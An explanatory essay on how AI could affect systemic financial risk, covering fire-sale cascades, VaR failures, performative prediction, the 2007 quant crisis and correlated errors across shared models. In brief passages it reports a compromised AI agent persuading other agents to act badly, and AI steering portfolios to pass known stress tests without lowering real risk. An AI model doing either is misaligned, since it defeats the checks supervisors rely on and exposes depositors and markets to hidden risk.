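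| Two separate groups of five, with all banks in a group lending to one another | 5 | 5 |

After the loss of 8, the first bank uses its own spare 1 and falls 7 short. In the fully linked network, nine lenders share the 7 and lose less than 0.8 each, so they survive. In the ring, one lender takes the whole 7, fails, and passes on 6. The shortfall shrinks by only 1 at each bank. After the loss of 12, the nine lenders in the fully linked network each lose more than 1.2, and all of them fail. Separate groups contain that loss, because the first bank's depositors absorb what its five-bank group cannot. However, a loss of 8, which the fully linked network would have absorbed, causes all five banks in the group to fail.

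Banks will not necessarily choose the safer pattern of lending. Acemoglu (2013), summarizing an earlier version of the work, explained that interest rates can lead a bank to consider the risk it imposes on its own lenders, but not the risk it imposes on its lenders' lenders. As a result, lending networks can have too many links or too few.

In the studies of real banking data that Gai and Kapadia reviewed, one bank's failure had relatively limited scope to spread in the US and the UK, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. But studies of loans alone miss the effect of falling prices. According to *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), defaults, shared holdings and forced sales can together cause a cascade that none of them would cause alone. A UK study by Caccioli and colleagues (2024), reviewed in *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), found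 that tests can severely underestimate fire-sale losses if they ignore assets that banks and other kinds of firm hold in common.

### What AI could change

AI could affect how fast firms sell assets, how far those sales move prices, and how many links connect the firms. The evidence on all three is limited.

AI will probably make selling faster. The clearest figures are for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. According to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), AI-driven ETFs replace their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share ETFs take much longer than a year. Several AI-driven ETFs traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, and the IMF takes this as a sign that they might sell together under stress. This is uncertain, because turnover includes purchases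 as well as sales, and most of the market traded heavily that month. These funds are also small, and funds that don't borrow have no leverage target that could force them to sell.

In a real market, selling 190 units in a minute would probably lower the price further than selling them over a month, because buyers need time to find money and decide. When Greenwood and colleagues let banks return to their targets gradually, total sales and losses did not change, but this follows from their assumption that price impact depends only on the amount sold. If fast selling raised the price impact from 0.5% to 1% per 100 units, the mild cascade would become the severe one.

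Automation could also remove managers' discretion over when to sell. If falling prices push a bank's assets from 20 to 25 times its equity, a manager can wait a week to see whether prices recover, while a program with a strict leverage target would sell at once. There is no evidence that AI systems follow such targets more strictly than people do, and a firm could just as easily program in the delay.

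AI could make asset sales move prices either more or less. The IMF's post, republished by CNBC Africa, suggests that wider use of AI strategies could deepen markets, so that each sale would move the price less. But this would help little in a crisis if the same programs stopped buying. Breeden warned in June that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress", as The Next Web (2026) reported. Data on this are weak. Nag (2026), in *Liquidity at the Speed of AI*, found that US share prices became more volatile when markets were less liquid, and took this as consistent with algorithms withdrawing. But less liquid markets are more volatile whichever traders withdraw, so the result can't show that algorithms were responsible. Laboratory tests offer more direct evidence on behaviour, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports collective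 fragility among LLM agents in simulated bank runs.

The number of links between institutions seems likely to grow as firms' AI agents start to deal directly with one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, finds a threshold for contagion between AI agents, much like the one for banks. Dividing agents into separate groups can contain a technical fault, but it may not be enough if a compromised agent can also persuade others to act badly, because messages can cross boundaries that faulty code cannot. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating the model to real data as the main open problem.

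If the results for banks carry over, extra links between agents would make small failures less frequent and large ones worse. Cecchetti and colleagues expect complex AI models to make indirect exposures, such as those to clients of clients, harder to see. They compare this danger to the one posed in 2008 by the insurer AIG, whose trading partners could not see most of its other commitments.

### AI as a buyer when others sell

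AI could absorb shocks, because a fire sale pushes prices below what the assets are worth and a program that detects this can profit by buying. It can value thousands of securities within seconds and does not panic. In the severe example, n is 1.52 after the first round. If such buyers bought just over a third of each round's sales (about 65 of the 190 in the first round) without the price moving, n would fall below 1 and the cascade would shrink.

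Buying at 65 takes money as well as good judgement. A fund that had borrowed 19 for every 1 of its own would have to sell as soon as the price fell again. The best buyers in a fire sale are investors with little debt who can hold on through further losses. AI could help a pension fund or insurer do this, but only if its managers let the program keep buying while its losses grow. In the Flash Crash, the fastest traders absorbed only a small part of the excess selling. Better forecasts would not have changed that unless their firms had also let them hold more.

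Better forecasts could make the first hours worse. A program that predicts the whole 9.5% fall can make more money by selling early and buying back near the bottom than by buying at once. Its early sales would speed up the fall, and its later purchases would help end it. Banks' survival would then depend on how much equity they had left when the buying began.

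## Uncertainty that past data cannot show

The example of a fire sale among ten banks had exact answers because it fixed each bank's debt, its rule for selling, and how far each sale moved the price. Real firms have to estimate these from past data. Their estimates can be wrong for several reasons, which people often confuse, and more data corrects only some of these errors.

Suppose that a lender wants to know how many of its borrowers will default next year.

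| | The lender's position | What more data would do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk | It has records of 100,000 similar loans, and about 2% default each year. It can't tell which borrowers will default, but it can expect about 2%. | Sharpen the estimate |
| Knightian uncertainty | A war might close the region's main port. There are no similar cases to count, so nobody knows the probability. | Little, because there are no more cases to collect |
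| Distribution shift | The largest local employer has closed, and borrowers no longer behave as they did in the records. | Old records mislead, but new ones help as they come in |
| Endogenous risk | The lender and its rivals all cut lending at once. House prices fall, and people default who would otherwise have repaid. | Little, if the records come from years when lenders acted separately |

One lender could face all four in the same year.

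The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations too close to unique for anyone to form such a group. The distinction is important because pooling removes risk, so an insurer that covers 100,000 houses can treat fires as a predictable annual cost. But Knight thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them by almost any similarity, so it matters how much one crisis resembles another.

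### Value at risk

Banks often limit trading losses by means of value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a set share of days. At the 99% level, that is one day in a hundred. If daily returns average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which traders call daily volatility, then

VaR at 99% = 2.33 × σ,

because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the middle.

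A model trained on calm days with 0.5% volatility sets its loss limit at 2.33 × 0.5%, or about 1.17%. If volatility then rises to 2%, the limit is only 0.58 standard deviations below the mean, and losses exceed it on about 28% of days. That is 70 breaches in a 250-day trading year, when the bank expected two or three. The average breach also grows from 1.3% to 2.4%. A loss of 4% or more, which would happen less than once in a trillion years under the calm-day model, happens about every 44 trading days.

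The bank measured the calm days correctly, so its mistake was to assume that they would continue, which is distribution shift. Knightian uncertainty comes in with q, the probability that tomorrow will be a turbulent day. The true chance of a breach is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 28%,

which is about 1.3% if q is 1% and 3.7% if q is 10%. Ten years of calm data would pin down calm-day volatility very precisely and reveal almost nothing about q.

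Real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so a bank can use a curve with fatter tails. This raises the loss limit, but a curve fitted only to calm days still describes only calm days. Updating the model with recent data works better, but slowly. After 20 turbulent days, a model fitted to the latest 250 days estimates volatility at 0.74% and gives a limit of 1.73%, which losses still exceed on about 19% of days.

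### How risk limits can create risk

Faster updating can also force banks to sell assets. Suppose that a bank's VaR is at its limit of 10 million. If its estimate of volatility rises from 0.5% to 2%, the VaR of the same holdings rises to 40 million, and the bank has to sell three quarters of them to return to the limit. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* how this can feed a fire sale, because falling prices raise measured risk and firms then cut their exposures further.

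*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) introduced the term "endogenous risk" and explained it with London's Millennium Bridge. On the day it opened, 10 June 2000, the bridge swayed so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails, and it then stayed closed for over 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, at a rhythm that happened to match the bridge's own. If a thousand people walk independently, they will almost certainly not all fall into step, and their pushes cancel out. But people on a moving floor all adjust their stance at the same moment, which moves the floor more. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined. Any amount of data from crowds of 150 would have suggested that the bridge was safe.

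Danielsson and Shin compared using ordinary risk models to playing roulette, where a gambler's bets don't affect the wheel. Trading is closer to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. Danielsson and Shin accepted that treating markets like roulette does little harm on normal days.

The crash of October 1987 is a clear financial example of uncertainty that past data cannot show. Many funds used portfolio insurance, which limited losses by selling shares according to a formula as prices fell. Formal portfolio insurance programs covered about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Under their formulas, the funds should have made around $12 billion of sales, but they had managed only about $4 billion, so some $8 billion remained to be sold when trading opened on Monday. The market fell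 by about 23% that day. The method worked for one small fund, but it assumed that there would always be enough buyers, and years of data from before it became popular could not have exposed that flaw.

Still, $8 billion was only about a quarter of 1% of the market. It could have caused a fall of that size only if buyers also stepped back or other investors were selling on similar rules. Danielsson and Shin think it likely that others were selling on similar rules, because many investors had informal rules for selling at set prices.

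Calm markets can increase risk. Before 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made large profits by betting that the prices of similar assets would move together. Its success attracted imitators, whose trades reduced the profit on each bet, and quiet markets encouraged the fund and its imitators to borrow more. A program trained on data from those years would have had an excellent record of the strategy's performance to learn from.

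### Mortgage models before 2008

House prices in the United States saw an unprecedented rise from 1998 to 2006, then fell steeply, and defaults climbed sharply from 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010). The years of rising prices misled lenders because rising prices hide bad loans. Suppose a family borrows 95 to buy a house for 100 and then cannot keep up the payments. If the house is now worth 120, they sell it, repay the loan and keep about 25. If it is worth 80, the lender loses at least 15. In records from years of rising prices, borrowers who cannot afford their loans therefore look almost as safe as those who can.

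Most risky US mortgages were bundled into securities that investors could buy, and rating agencies graded most of those securities as fairly safe, as the commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) describes. The agencies had little data on the newer, riskier kinds of loan, and little from times when house prices were flat or falling. Their models also assumed that defaults were less correlated than they were.

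A Moody's employee told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the rating agency's subprime model generated 1,250 economic scenarios for each pool of loans and predicted the losses in each. The scenarios relied on relationships that Moody's had estimated from past data, so generating more of them could not make up for what that data lacked. Moody's then adjusted the estimates until the predicted losses matched the views of its mortgage analysts. This added human judgement, but the analysts had lived through the same years of rising house prices.

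Stress tests did no better. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two firms that buy and guarantee mortgages, used a stress test to set how much capital they had to hold. Frame, Gerardi and Willen call that test "a spectacular failure". The regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and it tested too mild a fall in house prices. It could have corrected both mistakes with what was known at the time. Seven months before the market peaked, panellists at an industry conference were already asking whether house prices had overheated, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*. The mortgage losses were therefore mostly a case of distribution shift that people in the industry could identify in advance.

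The crisis that followed was harder to foresee. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in a paper also called *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that the mortgage losses were small. If half of a subprime market of nearly $1 trillion had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of each loan, they would have lost less than $250 billion. The crash of October 1987 cost investors about $600 billion in the US alone and did almost no harm to the wider economy. The losses in 2008 did more damage because of where they fell. State-regulated lenders made the loans, investment banks in New York packaged them, an insurer insured them through a French bank's London subsidiary, and towns across Europe bought the results. The information existed, but it was in separate places. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that an AI trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have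 learned nothing about the coming crisis. "Nothing" is too strong, since the data included the rise in house prices, but prices alone would not have shown that those towns were exposed.

### March 2020

The pandemic shifted the data much faster. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. A credit model trained on earlier recessions would have predicted a wave of defaults. Instead, the government sent households money, lenders let borrowers pause repayments, and the share of household debt in arrears fell during the year, partly because lenders recorded borrowers on a pause as up to date. Job losses no longer led to missed payments as they had before, so models that relied on that link would have overestimated defaults. A bank that overestimates defaults can also lose money, because it refuses good customers.

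Fraud models faced a similar problem. Before the pandemic, a run of online orders from an elderly customer who had always paid in shops was a reasonable warning sign. In April 2020, the customer was probably ordering online because of lockdown.

Systematic evidence on how AI models performed in those weeks is sparse. Meng and Chen (2026), in a third paper called *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, compared the US shareholdings of large investment managers, using a score that is 0 when two portfolios have nothing in common and 1 when they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average score rose to 0.131 in the second and third quarters of 2020, about a third above its usual level. This is weak evidence of herding in a crisis, although they call it direct. The second quarter began after the worst of the fall in share prices, and portfolios also become more alike without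 any trading when the shares that everybody holds rise fastest, as the largest technology shares did that summer.

### Why crises give AI so little to learn from

A typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, has one financial crisis every 43 years, according to the IMF data that Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann cite. One crisis in 43 years gives only a very rough estimate of a country's true rate. If crises occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 8 years to one in 1,700. Pooling 30 countries gives about 30 crises, which is much better, but many of those happened together in 2008 and hardly count as separate cases.

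Danielsson and colleagues argue that the details of financial crises are usually unique, partly because firms and regulators fix whatever failed last time, though they accept that crises have common causes that economic theory explains well. The 2022 version of their paper adds the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adapt their decisions to the rules they live under, so patterns from past behaviour can break down once an authority starts to act on them.

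A further reason, given by Danielsson (2024) in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, is that banks usually pursue profit but switch to survival in extreme stress. Statistics from normal times therefore describe banks with a different goal. If the switch happens on one day in a thousand, ten years of trading data contain two or three such days, probably all in the same month. Recording a million trades a day would not help much, because the data would still cover only those few days of stress. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result wrong-way risk. People trust AI more as it performs well in normal times, and then depend on it in extreme stress, when it has the least relevant data.

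This argument applies more strongly to the timing and details of a crisis than to the weaknesses that lead to one. Heavy borrowing and short-term funding recur often enough that similar cases can be grouped to estimate risk, as Knight described. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) cite studies that predict crises and accept that machine learning can help identify stress, though not a crisis without precedent.

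Whether people do better is also uncertain. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann concede that human supervisors also miss new dangers, but think they respond better because they can draw on history and theory. They cite 1914, when the approach of war set off a financial crisis unlike any that living officials had seen, and the authorities contained it using experience from other fields. Their case is plausible, but 1914 is one success, and human officials were also in charge in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve let banks fail.

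### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change what it predicts when people act on it. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a kind of distribution shift that the model causes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who learn what a credit model rewards and change their finances to match, after which the model no longer works.

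A simple example shows how this can happen in a market. Suppose that bad news alone would lower a price by 2%, and that investors who act on a forecast lower it by another half of whatever the forecast says:

price fall = 2% + 0.5 × predicted fall.

A model that predicts 2% sees a fall of 3%. After retraining on that result it predicts 3%, and the price falls 3.5%. The forecasts go on rising towards 4%, where prediction and outcome agree. In general, if news causes a fall of a and each predicted point causes b more, they agree at

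a / (1 − b),

the same multiplier as in a cascade of bank failures. With b at 0.9 the fall is 20%, and with b at 1 or more it has no limit. When b is negative, forecasts weaken themselves. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures, which then slow the disease.

At 4% the model makes no errors, but its forecast caused half of the fall. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would never reveal this, because the two match.

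Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general theory. A model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once people use it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data gives back the same model. In symbols,

θ* = the θ that minimises the average error on data from D(θ*).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after allowing for the effect of each possible model on the data. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. A stable model may not be optimal, because using a different model might have produced data that was easier to predict.

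Retraining does not always converge, and in the example it does so only if b is between −1 and 1. Firms also have to choose how often to release a new version, and releasing too often can shift the data so much that retraining never converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability however the model affects the data. But stability only means that retraining would no longer change the model. A market is performatively stable even if every forecast is for a 20% fall and the resulting selling causes one.

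### An April 2026 model of forecasting and herding

Meng and Chen combine this feedback with herding among AI investors, in a model of trading in one asset whose true value is v. Each AI investor i sees an imperfect signal:

signal = v + ρ × η + √(1 − ρ²) × νᵢ.

The error η is common to all the AI systems, and νᵢ belongs to one investor alone. The number ρ runs from 0, where the systems err independently, to 1, where they all make the same mistake. With many investors, the individual errors cancel out and the common one does not. The investors' orders then move the price:

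price = best public estimate of v + λ × net orders,

where λ is the price impact. Finally, the price changes the value itself, apart from ordinary news and growth:

v tomorrow = v today + β × (price − v today).

β is the share of the pricing error that carries over into the true value. For example, if a company's shares fall too far, it may have to pay more to borrow, which makes the company worth less.

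The three equations lead to a coupling r and a multiplier M:

r = φ × ρ × β / λ′ and M = 1 / (1 − r),

where φ is the share of investors using AI and λ′ is the price impact after allowing for the feedback. Meng and Chen put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and r between 0.15 and 0.35. M is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so feedback would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

Some of the results follow from the definitions. The formula for r multiplies by β, so if β is zero, r is zero and nothing amplifies losses. As Meng and Chen acknowledge, any model with a feedback loop has a multiplier of the form 1 / (1 − r). The new part of their model is how r depends on AI.

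The treatment of price impact is the weakest part of the model. Price impact, λ, falls as more investors use AI, because traders who set prices can partly predict the AI systems' common orders. Meng and Chen describe this as an erosion of depth, but they define λ as the inverse of depth, so a lower λ means a deeper market, which absorbs orders more easily. Since r divides by λ′, their multiplier grows as the market gets better at absorbing orders, which is the opposite of what happens in a fire sale. The value of r also depends on whether orders are counted in shares or in thousands of shares, because that choice changes λ but not φ, ρ or β. With their estimates, φ × ρ × β is about 0.12, so r falls within their range only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78.

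The estimates of the other quantities are indirect. Returns differed 36% less between pairs of managers who used AI than between pairs who did not, which gives ρ = 0.6 because ρ² = 0.36. But firms that mention AI in their filings may also resemble one another in size or style. The value of φ comes from the trend towards similar portfolios, which the model is supposed to explain. Meng and Chen say that β is the hardest to identify, because gradual learning by investors could produce the same pattern in prices.

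They also simulated 500 institutions over about 20 years. The largest fall in price was 13.8% when a tenth of the institutions used AI with fairly independent errors (ρ = 0.3), and 39.8% when nine tenths used AI with more similar errors (ρ = 0.7). This supports the general idea that common errors make crashes worse, but it does not confirm the formula for r, because the simulation uses a different rule, in which price impact rises after volatile periods.

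Another result is that when most investors use AI, ordinary volatility can be lower than before while extreme losses are larger, so a VaR model would lower its limit as the danger grew. A further result is that AI looks more accurate than it is because prices partly follow its forecasts, and people rely on it until their own judgement deteriorates. In the simulation, the move to AI takes about 8 years and the move back takes more than 15, but this difference depends on an assumed rate of skill loss taken from studies outside finance.

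### Preparing for crises that have not happened

History supplies only a few crises, but developers can simulate thousands. Simulation has worked in games. In 2019 Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann wrote that AI did not come close to people at games such as poker, where players hide their cards, and the 2022 version of their paper cites a program that had succeeded at poker by playing against itself. Trading differs from poker, which has fixed rules and opponents who all want to win. In a market, new kinds of firm and new products keep appearing, and a bank's aim can change overnight from profit to survival. A simulation in which banks sell whenever they exceed a leverage target can show accurately what that rule would cause, but it can't show whether real banks would follow it. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding dangerous combinations than for estimating how likely they are.

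Stress scenarios don't require probabilities. A bank can estimate what a 30% fall in house prices would cost it without deciding how likely one is, which makes scenarios well suited to Knightian uncertainty. They fail when nobody imagines a bad enough case, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They can also add to endogenous risk by forcing firms to sell into a falling market. British life insurers had to show that they would stay solvent if shares fell by another 25%. Danielsson and Shin recount that the authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and that the regulator weakened it in 2002, to avoid such forced sales. Firms can also prepare for a public test rather than for the danger itself. Danielsson expects AI to be good at steering a portfolio through a known stress test without reducing its underlying risk.

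Robust optimisation, instead of fitting a model to one distribution, picks the decision that does best in the worst case within a set U of plausible distributions:

choose θ to minimise the largest average loss over all distributions in U.

If the bank with the 1.17% limit let U include any volatility from 0.5% to 2%, it would hold a quarter of its original position. If volatility then reached 2%, losses would pass the limit on 1% of days, compared with 28% with the original position, and the bank would not have to sell anything. Even at 3%, which is outside U, losses would pass the limit on 6% of days instead of 35%. Caution in advance therefore also reduces the forced selling that spreads losses. However, the bank would give up three quarters of its profit on every calm day, while a competitor that didn't take this precaution would keep that profit for as long as the calm lasted.

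The set also has to allow for changes that the bank's own decisions cause. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) applies this kind of robustness to models whose use alters their data, but it addresses fairness rather than markets. No set covers every shock. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026), in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction*, distinguish robustness from resilience and argue that the damage from a crisis depends less on the first shock than on the response to it.

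LLMs weaken the claim in the 2019 paper that AI cannot reason about events it has not seen. A model trained only on price data has no relevant examples to draw on in a new kind of crisis. An LLM has been trained on histories of 1914, the 1930s and 2008, and can compare them with the present, much as human officials do. Given the documents, it could also have traced a chain of contracts from a mortgage lender to a European town. That would have been the most valuable help before 2008, when the information existed but nobody had put it together.

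The remaining difficulty is predicting other people's behaviour. In *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson (2024) warns that AI can extrapolate badly without a causal model. Even with a good one, it would have to guess how other banks and the central bank will act, which they may not have decided yet. If depositors heard that an AI expected their bank to fail, they could withdraw their money and cause the failure.

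Testing LLMs on past crises does not establish how well they would analyse a new one. An LLM asked to analyse data from 2007 has been trained on text about what happened in 2008, so a correct answer could come from recall rather than prediction. A fair test needs either a model trained only on text from before the crisis or a crisis that begins after the model's training ends. Small shocks happen often enough to test models on events after their training, but the reactions that matter most appear only in large shocks.

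## Shared models and failures that happen together

Firms that train models on the same historical data share its gaps. If every lender uses a model whose training data includes no fall in house prices, they may all be in trouble when prices fall. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to err together. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pest can ruin the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop.

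*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses loan applications as an example. If one bank misjudges an applicant, that person can normally try another, but banks that share a model may all refuse the same person.

### What correlation does to an average

Prices and total lending depend on what many firms do in sum, so independent mistakes largely cancel out. Suppose that N lenders each estimate next year's default rate. Each estimate is off by an error with variance s², and the errors of any two lenders have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of N variances and N × (N − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

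[N × s² + N × (N − 1) × r × s²] / N² = (1 − r) × s² / N + r × s².

The first term shrinks as more lenders join. The second does not contain N, so it stays the same however many lenders there are. If each lender's typical error is 1 percentage point, the typical error of the average is:

| Correlation between lenders | 10 lenders | 100 lenders | No limit on lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
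| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If any two estimates have a correlation of r, N estimates carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent ones. That number can never exceed 1 / r, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of LLMs that grade other models' answers. At a correlation of 0.5, estimates from a thousand lenders carry no more information than two independent estimates.

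The effect of correlation on rare failures is much larger. Suppose that ten models each fail on 1% of trading days. If they fail independently, all ten fail on the same day with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively never. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures come from one shared cause, such as an error in a data feed they all use. That cause occurs on 0.1% of trading days, so all ten fail together about once every four years. Testing each model separately would not reveal the change, because each one still fails on 1% of days.

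Testing the models in pairs also would not show how often all ten fail together. In this example, the failures of any two models have a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation would be the same if each of the 45 possible pairs had a separate cause that struck only those two models 0.1% of the time, but then all ten would fail together only about once in a trillion days. Most measurements of LLMs compare them in pairs, so they show that errors overlap but not how often every model fails at once.

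### The quant funds in August 2007

The best-known case of similar models causing trouble in a market came in 2007, before LLMs. Many hedge funds were using statistical models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides had about equal value, the funds expected to make money whether the market rose or fell. From 7 to 9 August, many of them suffered their worst losses ever.

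Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. They also calculated the results with 8-to-1 leverage.

| | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy without leverage | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
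| Strategy with 8 to 1 leverage | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |
| S&P 500 index | +0.62% | +1.44% | −2.95% | +0.04% |

The unleveraged strategy had typically moved 0.52% a day in 2006. Real funds did badly too. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week, according to *Wall Street Journal* reports that Khandani and Lo quote. Yet the wider market rose on the first two days.

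They think one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments, and set off a fire sale among similar funds. The shares these funds owned fell and the ones they had sold short rose, so they lost money on both. The funds held similar positions because they had searched the same historical data for the same patterns, and many also used the same few commercial risk models.

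Competition had also made the funds fragile, as it had Long-Term Capital Management a decade earlier. The simulated strategy earned 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into the same trades. To match the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 9:1.

Prices largely recovered on 10 August. A fund with 8 to 1 leverage that held its positions through the week would have lost about 2% to 6%, depending on how one adds up the daily returns. Many funds had already cut their positions and missed much of the rebound.

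A second paper with the same main title, by Khandani and Lo (2008), used records of individual trades and dated the start of the selling to July. It also found signs that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, withdrew capital starting on 8 August. The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative". But the quick reversal fits forced selling much better than bad news about the companies, which would have lowered prices permanently.

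Khandani and Lo attribute the losses more to the sudden sale of portfolios that overlapped with others than to any faulty algorithm. So models that are right on average can still cause a joint failure if they lead many indebted firms into the same positions. The funds' risk models had left out this danger. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would essentially never happen under a bell curve.

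### Choices that are good for each firm and bad for all

Each of the 2007 funds spread its money over hundreds of shares, which normally lowers risk. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification makes each bank safer but also makes a crisis more likely, because the banks become more alike.

Suppose two banks each have equity worth 5% of their assets, and there are two kinds of asset. In any year, each kind loses 6% of its value with probability 9% and 12% with probability 1%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than its equity.

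| | Each bank holds a different asset | Each bank holds half of both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 2.8% |

Diversification cuts each bank's risk of failure by almost three quarters but nearly triples the risk that both fail. It is still the better arrangement unless a double failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one. In *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020) accept that diversification makes joint failure more likely, but argue that the conclusion about diversification changes when banks manage their risk by value at risk.

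A shared model can also do harm without a crisis. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking. However accurate the human evaluators are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

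The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose two lenders will each finance one of three borrowers, who would bring profits of 10, 5 and 0. A lender's own ranking is correct 40% of the time and otherwise a random shuffle. The algorithm's is correct 43% of the time.

| | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Both lenders use their own rankings | 6.10 each |
| One uses the algorithm | 6.22 for that lender, 6.06 for the other |
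| Both use the algorithm | 6.08 each |

Each of the two lenders gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both switch, they end up slightly worse off than before. The loss falls on the lender that chooses second, because it has to take the algorithm's second choice even if the shared ranking is wrong, whereas a ranking of its own would let it judge the remaining borrowers independently.

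Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

In the lending example, the loss is below 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than 44% of the time. If the algorithm is correct less than about 42.6% of the time, using it is no longer the best choice for each lender in every case. Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which describes the 2021 gap as modest and limited to particular conditions. It also cites a proof that, if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as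 good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studied.

A shared model could do better than separate ones if it combined what all the firms know. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 job candidates, a shared average of every firm's estimates led to the best hires. Separate models did almost as well, and an ordinary shared model did worse than both. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would pay to collect all the firms' information in practice.

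Some of Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture applies poorly to credit. They point out that with a fixed number of jobs, monoculture changes who misses out but not how many do. Banks don't have a fixed number of loans to give, and often lend to anyone above a certain score. Hedden and Raghavan accept that under a fixed cutoff score, more people succeed when firms use different algorithms. If a shared model wrongly marks down a whole region, lending there can shrink, which can hurt borrowers the model never scored. Their results also concern the average quality of decisions, whereas a systemic crisis depends on the rare days when everybody is wrong at once.

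### How often LLMs make the same mistakes

Firms that buy LLMs from different companies may still get the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, usually with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

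Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more. But accurate models' errors were also more alike, even across developers. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got no interview. If the employers had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error. When employers competed for the same people, they hired best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity.

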